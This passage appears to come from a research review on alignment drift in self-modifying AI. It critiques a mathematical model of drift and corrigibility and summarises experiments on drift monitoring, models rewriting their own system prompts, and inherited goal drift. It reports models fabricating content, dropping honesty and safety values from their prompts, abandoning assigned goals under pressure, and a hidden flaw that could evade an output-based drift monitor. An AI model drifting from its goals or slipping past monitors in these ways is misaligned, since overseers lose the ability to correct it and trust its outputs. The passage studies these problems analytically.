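With ηG = 0.4, τ* is 0.2 if T = 0.1 and 0.56 if T = 0.5. A useful safety guarantee would be that τ never falls below some level c. By Nagumo's condition, the interval from c to 1 is forward invariant exactly when c ≤ τ*. Even if people spent all their time checking (T = 1), the highest value c could take is 0.71. Catalini and colleagues also expect G to grow as computing power increases, which lowers τ* unless people spend more time checking or better tools make their checking more effective. Using AI to check AI may make the measured gap look smaller, but η rises if both AIs make the same mistakes.

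The model also does not address the question on which Christiano and Gillen disagree. Its equation is linear in τ, so for constant T and G every starting value leads to τ*, and the basin has no edge. The correction term (1 - τ)T is largest when the AI is completely misaligned, which assumes that such an AI accepts correction as readily as any other. In a model with a corrigibility basin, correction would have to fail once τ became too low. Catalini and colleagues assume their equation rather than fit it to data from AI systems, so it shows what follows from their assumptions about drift, not how fast real systems drift.

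### Experiments on drift

A practical alternative is to measure drift and stop when it becomes too large. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. Their drift index combines changes in the output's meaning, vocabulary, format and statistics. They set a limit of 0.44 using 18 calibration tasks with three cycles each.

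Average drift was 0.34, while quality rose by 18% in coding, 17% in mathematics and 4% in truthfulness. However, the standard deviation of the drift was 0.12, so the limit was less than one standard deviation above the average, and some tasks may have exceeded it. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations of the rules the system was meant to preserve, more than half of them fabrications. The paper also gives two contradictory figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

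The limit resembles the zero level of a barrier certificate, but Sahoo and colleagues have no inequality that prevents the next cycle from crossing it, so their program can only stop after a crossing. The index measures change in the output, so a model with a hidden flaw could score well as long as its answers stayed similar.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had converged. Stroganov ran each model nine times, three with instructions to improve itself, three to make itself happier, and three to do whatever it liked. Runs could last up to 20 iterations, though one continued to 101.

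To check whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov had each model compare answers produced with an old and a new prompt, without telling it which was which. Stroganov counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

| Model | Runs that declared convergence | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
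| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

"Convergence" here means that the model chose to stop, not that its prompts approached a limit. The choice of state matters here too. GPT-4o replaced about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt at each step of its improvement runs, but its answers showed no reliable difference. In one happiness run, Gemini moved among a few personas, such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, and kept returning to earlier ones. Its prompts stayed within a familiar range without settling, like a trajectory that keeps moving inside an invariant set.

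Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt lost at least one of four groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) present in an earlier version. The value words in final prompts overlapped somewhat more within the same model (0.59 on average) than between different models (0.48). Stroganov takes this as evidence of attractors, and warns that the analysis covers what the prompts state, not how the models behave.

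The experiment can't show how wide such a basin is, because every run started from the same empty prompt. The model's weights also stayed fixed, so they could have kept producing the same values whatever the prompt contained. A direct test would be to start some runs from prompts with bad values and check whether the model removes those values.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) comes closer to such a test, because it places models in a situation where drift has already occurred. In one experiment, a model took over a simulated stock-trading task from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, under pressure to abandon its assigned goal. Recent models generally resisted this pressure when they started the task themselves, but remained susceptible when they inherited a history of drift. More explicit instructions helped some models resist, though the effect varied between model families.
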